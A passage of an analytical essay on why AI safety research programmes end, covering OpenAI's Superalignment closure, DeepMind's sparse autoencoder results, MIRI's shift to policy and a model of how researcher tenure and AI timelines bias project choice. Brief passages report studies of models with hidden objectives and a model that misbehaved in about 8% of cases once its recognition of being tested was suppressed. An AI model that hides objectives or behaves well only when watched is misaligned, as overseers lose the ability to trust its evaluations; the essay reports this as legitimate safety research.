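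They also said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. If so, his absence left the team short of computing power, and the shortage then led more people to leave. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. In that case, Sutskever's absence may have made little difference, and the company never really provided what it had promised.

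Both versions support the view that OpenAI withheld resources and that people left partly as a result. They differ on whether one person staying longer could have prevented it. Keeping him on the payroll clearly wasn't enough, since he remained on it for six months without taking part in the team's work.

### Other explanations for the closure

In 2024, The Decoder considered another explanation, that OpenAI's managers had cut the safety team's resources because they thought AI as capable as people was further away than the team believed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a harsher version, in which people who expect a great evil adopt ever more extreme beliefs until their organisation pushes them aside. However, OpenAI gave Leike's role to its co-founder John Schulman, who also thought that such AI could come soon. He would have been an odd choice if managers had wanted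 someone who expected it later.

After Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", and that experience with real models could guide later work. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical methods for future systems to testing the models OpenAI was already developing. The strategy is reasonable, but Altman and Brockman did not claim that the team's methods had failed, and they published the strategy only after the team had closed.

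The team had not finished its work either. It existed for ten and a half months of a planned 48, or about 22%. The evidence better supports the explanation that OpenAI absorbed the work into other teams. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But he estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left by then.

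### What the team published and who continued it

The team's best-known paper is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which came out that December. People supervising a superintelligence would be weaker than the system they supervised. No such system existed, so the team had a weak AI model supervise a strong one. They trained a small model on a task, used its imperfect answers as training labels for a much larger model, and measured how far the larger model surpassed its teacher:

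share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 84% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 80%. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 was the teacher and GPT-4 was the student, the team's best method reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

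In March 2024 the team released Transformer Debugger, a tool for finding out why a small language model produces a particular output. The three papers that OpenAI published after the team closed in May covered models that help people find mistakes in code, a way to train models to write solutions that a weaker system can check, and sparse autoencoders. Most of this research must have been under way before the closure, so anyone judging by publication dates alone would wrongly conclude that the team was most active after it closed.

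The adversarial strand produced no major paper before the team closed, but *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and its collaborators, tested almost exactly this idea. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. OpenAI also worked on robustness after the closure, and in November 2024 it published a method for automatically generating varied attacks on its models.

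| Strand of the 2023 plan | At OpenAI after May 2024 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Models that find mistakes; monitoring of written reasoning | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute |
| Generalisation | Little published | Anthropic |
| Robustness | Automatically generated attacks | Many labs and universities |
| Automated interpretability | Sparse autoencoders; models with few connections | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
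| Adversarial testing | Experiments on deceptive behaviour, with Apollo Research | Anthropic |

Of the team's research strands, generalisation best fits the explanation that OpenAI abandoned the work because its researchers left, since Burns and Leike both took it to Anthropic. Schulman, who had replaced the team's original leaders, had also left by August 2024, so OpenAI lost all of them within three months.

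None of the five strands was abandoned, but OpenAI gave up the combined programme, which had its own staff, a four-year deadline and reserved computing power. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage also blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody seems to have published a list of these ideas, so it is impossible to say whether another lab has tried them since.

### Later changes at OpenAI

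OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since then. The teams involved had different jobs, and not every change ended a research line, though the changes are often listed together as if each had.

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests models for catastrophic risks before release. Its founder, Aleksander Mądry, moved to research on reasoning in July 2024. OpenAI told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but someone who saw the announcement told The Information that the new position looked much less prominent. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led Preparedness after him and became the company's head of recruiting in 2025. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to run the team in February 2026. Preparedness survived these changes of leader, perhaps partly because OpenAI needs its tests for every major release.

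OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. The team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for highly capable AI. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. Brundage later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, and continued his work there. His former colleagues moved to other departments. Because the team did mostly policy work, its closure is weak evidence about how long technical projects last.

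OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the team as Superalignment's successor, but according to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described it as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI. If that is accurate, the team did not continue Superalignment's research, and its closure was not a second failed attempt at that research. OpenAI said that the members had moved to similar work but did not say where. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned in July.

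Safety Systems, which works on the safety of OpenAI's released models, changed leaders the same month. Johannes Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 and taken over from Lilian Weng in 2024. When he left, Saachi Jain became interim head under Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice president of research and safety. Sandhini Agarwal, who had also led safety teams, left in July too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes these exits as part of wider changes that also affected sales and operations leaders, and one source called the departures overall a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leadership. The safety leaders may therefore have left for reasons that had little to do with safety.

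### Whether safety belongs inside research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in important decisions. He also said faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, according to Gizmodo. A separate team may find a problem only when a model is nearly finished and hard to change. Researchers who work beside the developers can find it earlier and are more likely to have access to the latest model.

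Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Its manager may also be responsible for delivering the model on time. Gizmodo raises the possibility that OpenAI was simply removing obstacles to faster releases, but notes that there is no direct evidence of this in Heidecke's case.

Much of this argument concerns decisions about the next release, but a multi-year project also has to keep its resources. Even a small risk of losing them at each budget review adds up over a long project. A four-year project whose budget OpenAI reassesses every quarter goes through 16 reviews. If each review carried an independent 5% risk of a crippling cut (an invented figure), the project would have a 44% chance of getting through all 16 without one (0.95¹⁶).

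A separate team does not solve this problem by itself. Superalignment had its own leaders and name and a public promise, but still depended on other executives for computing power. Integration could help a long project if model developers found its results useful. It would probably help less with research on systems that do not exist yet, because that research does not improve any current product.

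### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a scientific reason for reducing its work on sparse autoencoders, which separate the overlapping features inside a model. In the simplest version, the tool turns the model's internal activity x, a long list of numbers, into a list of features f, then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises

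|x − x̂|² + λ Σf,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and no feature can be negative. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. The hope is that the few features active at any moment will each have a clear meaning.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped detect prompts in which a user had harmful intentions. It compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler method that multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. The important test used kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training, because real attackers keep inventing new ones. The linear probes did very well and the autoencoders did worse. Training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed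 about half the gap.

The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and to try other directions. The order of events fits a change of mind caused by evidence, since the disappointing results came first and the researchers published them along with the decision. Neel Nanda and his colleagues also stayed at DeepMind and kept doing interpretability research, which would be surprising if management had simply withdrawn its support.

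*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provided further evidence for this. It compared similar methods with simpler ones on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. The paper was not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote it.

DeepMind's negative results came from tests of whether autoencoders could detect something researchers already knew to look for. Autoencoders may be more useful for finding something unexpected. In an Anthropic experiment, they were among the tools that helped teams discover a model's hidden objective. DeepMind's researchers did not call the method useless, and although the company had reduced its work on autoencoders, it released a large new set of them, with related tools, for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

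### MIRI's retreat from technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work on agent foundations and stopped for more than one reason. In 2018 it announced that it was pursuing new technical directions and would keep most of the results private by default. Two years later Nate Soares, then its executive director, said that this research had largely failed, in the sense that he and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

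If the person in charge couldn't separate these causes, outsiders have little chance of doing so. Another team could still try the approach if the execution was bad, but a flaw in the theory would be a good reason for everyone to stop. The problem is worse because the work was private, so nobody outside MIRI could continue the experiments, whereas another lab can look at DeepMind's results on autoencoders and disagree. This may be the clearest case of abandonment described here, although former staff could still be using some of the ideas elsewhere.

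MIRI's older, public work on agent foundations ended differently, with the change of strategy coming before the departures. In January 2024 the organisation announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent foundations team left later that year. The stated reason for the change was mainly a judgement about time. Someone who expects dangerous systems within five years may have no use for a theory that needs 20 more years of work, even if the theory is sound.

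Not everyone shared that judgement, and the research line carried on after MIRI, its largest supporter, gave up the work. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* while at MIRI, has continued to work on related questions, as have researchers at universities and small non-profits.

### Counting what has stopped

Individual cases can't show how often safety research ends for each reason. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, which Gavin Leech and colleagues have compiled every year since 2023, is the closest thing to a register of the field. It lists research agendas, the people working on them, and recent output from each agenda. The 2024 edition has separate lists for agendas with no public output that year and for agendas known to be inactive.

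These lists are a good place to look for abandoned research, but counting their entries doesn't show how many research lines were abandoned for each reason, and no such count seems to have been published. A silent group may be working on something confidential or writing a long paper. The compilers also merge, split and rename agendas between editions, so an entry can disappear while its researchers are still working.

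A better count would start with every agenda in the 2023 edition and track its researchers and budget as well as its name. When an agenda stopped, someone would have to ask its former members whether they first lost funding, researchers or confidence in the work. The results would also depend on what was being counted, since MIRI's work on agent foundations would be an ending in a count of organisations but not in a count of research lines.

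Published papers offer another measure. The fall in agent foundations' share of safety papers, which *Whose Safety?* reported, looks like a research line close to extinction. But the total number of safety papers in the study rose from 34 to 1,282, and multiplying the totals by the shares gives the number of papers on each topic:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
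| Agent foundations, share | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations, papers | about 6 | about 8 |
| Interpretability, share | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Interpretability, papers | about 19 | about 417 |

So the number of papers on agent foundations did not fall. The study found 37 over the six years, including about 23 from 2021 to 2024, or roughly six a year. With numbers this small, a difference of two papers could easily be due to chance or to how the language model classified a few abstracts. Interpretability's share also fell, although about 22 times as many papers appeared in 2025 as in 2020.

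The study also leaves out much of the relevant work because it covers only the main programmes of ten conferences, excluding workshops, journals and preprints. Agent foundations researchers often publish in the excluded venues or on online forums. *Embedded Agency*, for example, first appeared as a series of online posts. The field could have shrunk or grown considerably outside these conferences without changing the count.

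The falling share shows that agent foundations attracted almost none of the new researchers who entered AI safety. With so few recruits, a small research line could end after a few departures. If four or five groups produce six papers a year, losing one group removes about a fifth of the output, and there may be nobody ready to replace that group.

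## Whether a short expected stay changes which projects get chosen

A researcher who expects to stay for two years may never start a project that needs five. Such a project leaves no trace, because there is no team to close and no unfinished work for a successor to find. This could be one reason agent foundations attracts so few newcomers, though that is only a guess.

The argument is that researchers have some choice about what they work on, expect to leave within a few years, and gain less from work that colleagues finish after they have gone. They would therefore prefer short projects, even when a long one would be worth more to everyone else.

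Any of these steps could fail. Researchers at a frontier lab don't choose their projects freely if managers assign their work or control the chips it needs. At OpenAI, for example, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. A theorist who needs little computing power has more freedom to choose.

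The expected stay is how long a researcher, when choosing a project, thinks they will remain. It can differ a lot from how long they actually stay. If someone plans to stay ten years but leaves after two because a rival makes an unexpected offer, the move may wreck the project, but it can't have influenced the choice of project. Departure rates are therefore only a rough substitute for expected stays.

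Researchers also keep some of the benefit of work they leave behind. OpenAI published three papers with Jan Leike's name on them after he left. Shares can give a former employee a stake in the company's later success. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI before his few months at Anthropic, still holds OpenAI equity, according to an AFP interview in The Standard (2026). But a former employee can't win a promotion for the result or argue for the company to use it, and may never see it if the lab keeps it private.

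### A model of the choice

Suppose a researcher can do four one-year projects in a row, each worth 1, or a single four-year project worth V. They value a result in full if they are still at the lab when it is done, and at a fraction φ of its full value if they have left. If φ is 1, they care just as much about the result after leaving, and if φ is 0, they don't care about it at all.

At a constant departure rate h, the chance of still being at the lab after t years is e^(−ht). On average, a result that arrives after t years therefore counts for this share of its value:

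w(t) = φ + (1 − φ)e^(−ht).

The researcher prefers the long project if V is greater than

[w(1) + w(2) + w(3) + w(4)] / w(4).

When φ is 1, this threshold is 4, so the researcher picks whichever option is worth more. When φ is 0 and h is 0.20, the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI, the four shares are 0.82, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.45. Dividing their sum, 2.49, by 0.45 gives a threshold of about 5.5. This researcher would choose short projects worth 4 in total over a long project worth 5.

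| How much a result counts after leaving, φ | h = 0.11 (Anthropic) | h = 0.20 (OpenAI) | h = 0.94 (OpenAI's AGI safety staff, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rate of 0.94 comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's rough estimate of the losses in 2024. If researchers had expected departures to continue at that rate and had placed no value on the work after leaving, a four-year project would have had to be worth about 27 to attract them, so almost nobody would have started one.

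However, that figure falls from 27 to 8 if a result keeps a tenth of its value for someone who has left. If it keeps half its value (φ = 0.5), no departure rate can raise the threshold above 4.7. People who expect to leave very soon will miss the end of most short projects too, so they have less reason to prefer them. How much researchers care about the work after leaving can therefore matter more than how quickly they leave. Someone who went into safety research because they fear a catastrophe has a good reason to want the work finished, even if someone else finishes it.

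### What the model leaves out

With a φ of 0.5, the model gives departing researchers half the benefit of a long project they left unfinished, and also half the benefit of short projects they never began. If they get nothing for projects they never began, the threshold at OpenAI's rate falls from 4.5 to 3.8, and the bias reverses to favor starting the long project, because even someone who leaves after a month gets half its benefit. In practice, credit probably depends on how much work the researcher did before leaving.

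Long projects also tend to produce something along the way. Chris Olah and his colleagues, for example, published the Circuits work as a series. If half the value of the four-year project arrives in equal yearly instalments and the rest at the end, the threshold at OpenAI's rate falls from 5.5 to 4.6 with a φ of 0. But a mathematical proof may be worth very little until it is complete.

A good project can lead someone to stay longer. Andrew Tulloch reportedly delayed leaving Meta until the company had launched its new models. If people often stay to finish what they started, those on long projects leave at a lower rate, and the model overstates the bias against such projects. But a researcher who knows they will leave after exactly two years, perhaps because a contract ends, faces a harder limit. With a φ of 0, they would not choose a four-year project however valuable it was.

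The most important omission so far is the lab's loss when a researcher leaves. The calculations have assumed that the long project keeps its full value for everyone else, but departing researchers often take knowledge with them. Suppose each departure during a project halves the project's value, and a replacement arrives at once. At a departure rate of 0.20, a one-year project keeps 90% of its value on average and a four-year project keeps 67%. The long project would then have to be worth 5.4 for the lab to prefer it, almost the same as the 5.5 required by a researcher who doesn't care about the work after leaving.

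At a lab that handles departures badly, a preference for short projects may therefore be best for everyone, and persuading researchers to be more patient would only produce more half-finished work. The preference does the most harm at a lab where successors could easily have finished a long project.

### When a result may come too late

Unlike most other scientists, safety researchers may also hurry because they expect AI systems to become dangerous before a long project is finished. Estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability are called timelines.

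Suppose there is a 50% chance that within four years any new result will come too late to matter. At a constant rate, this is ln(2)/4, or 0.17 a year. This risk acts like a departure rate with a φ of 0, because a result that comes too late is worth nothing to anyone. Alone, it raises the threshold from 4 to about 5.3. Adding OpenAI's departure rate raises the threshold to about 7.6 for a researcher who places no value on the work after leaving.

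Only part of that increase is a problem for society. If dangerous systems arrive before the research is done, everyone shares the loss, so even a public-spirited researcher should require a project to be worth at least 5.3. But society loses nothing merely because someone else finishes the work, so a project worth 6 or 7 would still be worth doing, even though this researcher would turn it down. With a φ of 0.5, the threshold is 6.0, so researchers reject a much smaller range of good projects.

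Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table counts time from the end of 2026 and treats each date as the point by which there is an even chance that new safety results will come too late. This is a simplification, since some safety work would still matter after that.

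| Even chance of being too late by | Threshold for society | Threshold for the researcher (h = 0.20, φ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 15 | 24 |
| End of 2030 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| End of 2035 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| End of 2045 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

AI timelines matter more than researcher departures if advanced AI is very close. If it is at least ten years away, timelines barely affect a four-year project, and most of the bias in project choice comes from how long researchers expect to stay.

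### Whether short timelines make long projects pointless

People who follow AI closely disagree about which row of that table is right. Coxon told AFP in November 2026 that using AI to do AI research could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2025 for timelines of several decades. He doubts that AI systems could set off a sudden acceleration just by improving their own software, and he expects some abilities that come easily to people to remain hard for machines.

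Coxon has acted on his own forecast. He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but "I think there's not enough time for that", and he now favours political action to slow the companies down. He is one person and was not on a safety team, but his reasoning is similar to MIRI's when it put policy ahead of research in 2024. Expected job tenure had little to do with either decision.

Forethought takes a more moderate view. It says that experienced researchers who can start immediately should plausibly focus on the shorter scenarios, where they may be able to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more. But it also estimates that, assuming no takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research were automated in 2035 rather than 2027. Even for these researchers, then, focusing on the shorter scenarios is the better choice only if it reduces risk by at least that much more.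 Forethought adds that delaying some work that is slow to produce results has drawbacks.

Some problems can't be made shorter, which is the main reply to the claim that long projects are pointless. When each step depends on the one before, four people can't do four years' work in one year. In Olah's research, researchers had to identify features and find neurons that respond to several things before anyone had a reason to build tools to separate those responses. If a problem needs eight years and dangerous systems are ten years away, someone has to start within two years. If the field waits for proof that timelines are long, it won't have enough time left to finish.

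Judging every project by its delivery date is also risky. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to this in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its move to more practical work. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they thought would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The examples of Newton and Darwin are also misleading because people forget the curious scientists who worked for decades without success.

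DeepMind's team gives a recent example of a short project that succeeded. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers identified and subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to that recognition, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers could do this quickly because others had spent years learning how to find and change such patterns, so the example also shows that short projects can depend on long ones.

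Unfinished research may have some value even if timelines are short. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that it could guide the AI systems that later take over the research. Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, disagrees because he thinks short timelines make long-term research less useful, probably by a factor of ten, and that it takes time away from work on existing models or on policy. If short projects kept all their value, a tenfold reduction would raise the threshold in the model from 4 to 40. His figure is a guess, but a small chance that an AI system will finish a project clearly doesn't restore the project's full value.

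### Theories and evidence about managers

*Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results* (Narayanan, 1985) models a similar choice by a company manager who knows more about the decision than the shareholders do. The manager can build a reputation sooner and earn higher wages by choosing an option that produces profits quickly, even if another would be better for the shareholders. The incentive is weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and in riskier firms.

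In this theory, a manager can benefit from quick results without leaving. A safety researcher who publishes an impressive paper in the first year may get a rise or more staff at the same lab, or offers from other labs. Longer stays alone would therefore not remove the preference for quick work, although the result about contracts suggests that more security would weaken it. But this is a mathematical argument about managers, not a measurement, and it applies to researchers only if their employers can't easily tell which projects are the most valuable.

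In Pogach's (2015) theory, from *Short-Termism of Executive Compensation*, high-return projects may last longer than a manager's time in the job, so successive managers have conflicting interests. Shareholders respond with contracts that encourage short-sighted decisions. If the same applies at an AI company, the employer may be choosing short projects because it knows its researchers will leave. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a lab that loses half of a project's value with each departure has good reason to avoid long projects.

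Other economists predict the opposite bias. Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, argues that managers prefer long projects because these let them extract more from the firm at its owners' expense, so some firms do better by insisting on short ones. Similarly, a researcher on a four-year project can go a long time without having to show that it works. Someone who expects to leave after two years might even like such a project, since they will be gone before anyone can call it a failure.

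The form of pay could push researchers toward either shorter or longer projects. Narayanan (1996) argues in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon* that managers paid only in cash invest too little in the long term, that those paid only in shares invest too much, and that a mixture of cash and restricted shares can produce the right amount. Many researchers at frontier labs own shares, which gives them some interest in what happens after they leave. But shares reward work that raises the company's value, and a safety project that would delay a profitable model may lower it.

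The best evidence on managers comes from Flammer and Bansal (2017), who studied shareholder votes on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. They compared companies where a proposal barely passed with companies where it barely failed. These companies should be similar in other ways, because a difference of a few votes is almost a matter of chance. The companies that adopted the proposals later invested more in innovation, and their value and operating performance also rose.

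This is good evidence that decision-makers respond to changes in how long they must wait for their rewards. It applies better to the executives who allocate a lab's computing power than to the researchers who request it. Executives control budgets and shareholders can observe profits, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a safety project has succeeded. The votes also changed the executives' pay rather than how long they expected to stay.

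### Scientists with longer and more tolerant funding

The most relevant evidence about researchers themselves comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares scientists funded under two systems in American biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that supports people rather than specific projects, funded scientists for five years at a time, treated the first review leniently, and reduced the money gradually if it decided not to renew. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, typically awarded grants of three to five years for a defined project, and the money stopped if a renewal failed.

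The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied on more ordinary funding. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group so that its record before the appointments was similar to that of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

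The HHMI scientists had both more successes and more failures, which suggests that they took bigger risks, as the theory predicts for people who can survive a few disappointing years. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, we would expect more successes but not more failures. Still, HHMI chooses people for their promise, and its judges may have seen something that didn't show in their publication records. The science blog Nintil says the effect may be too good to be true and doubts that the model can work beyond a narrow elite.

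The main limitation for AI safety is that HHMI changed several things at once. Its scientists had more time, generous budgets, detailed feedback, freedom to change direction and a lot of prestige. A lab that guaranteed its researchers five years in their jobs without guaranteeing computing power would copy only the first of these. The study is also about how long funding lasts, and doesn't directly examine people who expect to change employer. It supports the idea that security leads to riskier projects, but not any particular value of φ.

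### Before and after academic tenure

Job security changes more sharply at American universities. A new professor typically spends several years on probation, then either loses the job or gets academic tenure, which is close to a job for life. If people avoid long or risky projects when their position is insecure, professors' research should change after they get tenure.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines for five years before and five years after they got tenure. The number of papers they published rose steeply during probation and typically peaked in the year before tenure. It then stayed high in laboratory-based fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in fields such as mathematics, economics and sociology. The same pattern appeared among people who got tenure six years after their doctorate and those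 who got it 14 years after, so the timing followed the tenure decision rather than age or experience.

About two-thirds of the professors also took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, though almost all continued at least one old one. Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty by whether a paper drew on unusual combinations of earlier work. Novel papers became more common after tenure, while papers among the most-cited 5% in their subfield became less common. This fits the idea that people take more risks once they can't easily lose their jobs.

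| | HHMI compared with ordinary funding | After academic tenure compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| What became more secure | Research money | The job |
| Novel or risky work | More | More |
| Highly cited papers | Many more | Fewer |
| What else could explain it | Selection, larger budgets, prestige | Seniority, different duties |

The fall in citations is a reason to doubt that longer stays would automatically improve safety research. The professors tended to publish their most-cited paper during probation, when they were under the most pressure. Some of the later work may take longer than five years to be recognised, but deadlines may also help people concentrate on their best ideas.

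The evidence that tenure affects how much researchers produce is stronger than the evidence that it affects what they work on. Output changed sharply around the tenure decision, with no such break among similar researchers in other kinds of jobs, including those at American government laboratories. Novelty rose without an obvious break, so it could have grown with seniority. Tripodi and colleagues say their results don't prove that tenure caused the change. They also measured novelty rather than how long projects took, and a novel paper can take three months.

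Researchers at frontier labs usually don't know when they will leave, so they are under less pressure to finish by a certain date than professors on probation, who know roughly when their tenure decision will come. Academic tenure mainly protects people from dismissal. Many safety researchers leave by choice, and that protection would not change how long they expect to stay.

### Product priorities and computing budgets

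Press accounts of cutbacks in long-term research at AI companies mostly blame the employers' priorities. Ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times for a February 2026 report that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" in December after Google's new model did better than OpenAI's on independent tests. One former employee said companies want the best model every quarter.

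Several people close to OpenAI told The Irish Times that researchers outside language models were often refused computing power, or got too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the company's video and image generators also felt neglected. Even a researcher who planned to stay for 20 years would then have good reason to choose a short project on language models. The newspaper doesn't quote anyone who says they chose a project because they expected to leave.

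Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both sides could be right, because a multi-year effort to improve how language models reason is long-term research but does not help a researcher who wants to try a different approach. Chen gave no breakdown, so it is hard to know how much of the total goes to safety research.

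Some researchers at Google DeepMind similarly told Nolan that the effort to improve and sell Gemini was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted them. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products. These accounts come from a few people, some of whom had left, and concern research in general. The clearest parallel in safety is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which struggled to get computing power even though it had a four-year plan and leaders who wanted to carry it out.

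DeepMind has also slowed publishing, reportedly introducing tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers in 2025. Authors are therefore more likely to leave before their papers appear. In the model, though, the same delay reduces the value of short and long projects by the same proportion when φ is 0, so it doesn't favour either. It makes published research as a whole less attractive than product work, whose benefits the researcher may see sooner.

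### Conferences and models that are soon replaced

The main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each meet once a year, with submission dates spread across the calendar. Even a researcher with a permanent job has a reason to choose projects that fit between these dates if they want a steady record of conference papers. Academics face the same deadlines, so deadlines alone can't explain a difference between universities and companies.

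Publishing can also discourage careful work on a long project. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) in a personal capacity, points out that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of whether researchers have understood a model, so they make progress by passing slightly stricter tests each time. But a paper is unappealing to write if its result looks no more impressive than an older one, even if the evidence for it is much better. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more, which would help whether or not researchers stayed longer in their jobs.

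Fast progress in AI favours short projects on particular models, but it also raises the value of long projects on general principles. A four-year study of one model's weaknesses makes little sense if the company will withdraw the model after a year. But Gao expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and sees this as a reason to look for knowledge that will still apply to them.

DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards shorter-term work, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives rapid AI progress and the field's mixed record as reasons. The team felt that its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders had taught it little about whether they could fulfil their original promise. It now recommends testing ideas early on a concrete task, and a summary of the post advises researchers to set a time limit on open-ended exploration. The team does not mention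 how long its members expect to stay.

Comparing the three labs doesn't support a simple link between departures and short projects either. Anthropic has the lowest estimated departure rate and has pursued ambitious interpretability for years, which fits the argument. But DeepMind's retention was almost as high in SignalFire's data, and its team has moved to more practical work. OpenAI had the highest departure rate, yet Gao's colleagues there are still trying to understand small models completely. Three labs are far too few to establish a pattern, and each lab's choice may reflect the views of a few people.

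### When the lack of long projects makes people leave

Even if short stays did coincide with short projects, the projects could be causing the departures. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years because he wanted to pursue research that was hard to do there. He was interested in how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. According to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

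Tworek was not a safety researcher, but his case reverses the usual argument. He had stayed much longer than most of his colleagues and still wanted to start a long project. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with his scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. So this may have been an ordinary disagreement about which long-term research to pursue, rather than a refusal to pursue any.

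Tom Hurd of Zeki has noticed that the more research-minded staff at DeepMind want to look for opportunities elsewhere. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and founded his own company. But the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned high pay at rival companies, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. A shift towards products may explain some of these departures, but not necessarily most of them.

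Suppose 40 of a hypothetical lab's 100 researchers work on long projects. The lab stops supporting this work, 30 of the 40 leave within a year, and the other ten continue. The lab has lost 30% of its researchers, and the share working on long projects has fallen from 40% to 14%. Someone comparing labs using only these figures could easily conclude that high turnover had made people choose short projects, although nobody had changed their choice.

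The order of events would help separate the two explanations, as it does when a team closes, but employment records do not show how long people expected to stay. A lab would have to ask researchers about this when they choose a project, and record which other projects they considered. It could then compare people in the same team, who face the same product pressure and have the same computing budget. If those who expected to leave soon regularly turned down longer projects that their colleagues accepted, the expected stay would probably be having its own effect on project choice.

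## What keeps a project going after its people leave

A lab can't keep everyone, but it can make a project depend less on the people who leave. It can spread knowledge through the team, publish it, make leaving harder, or move the work to an institution outside the company. It may also be able to use AI systems to keep records or do some of the research. There is little evidence from inside AI companies, so most of the evidence below comes from software projects, inventors and government research.

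### How many people a project can afford to lose

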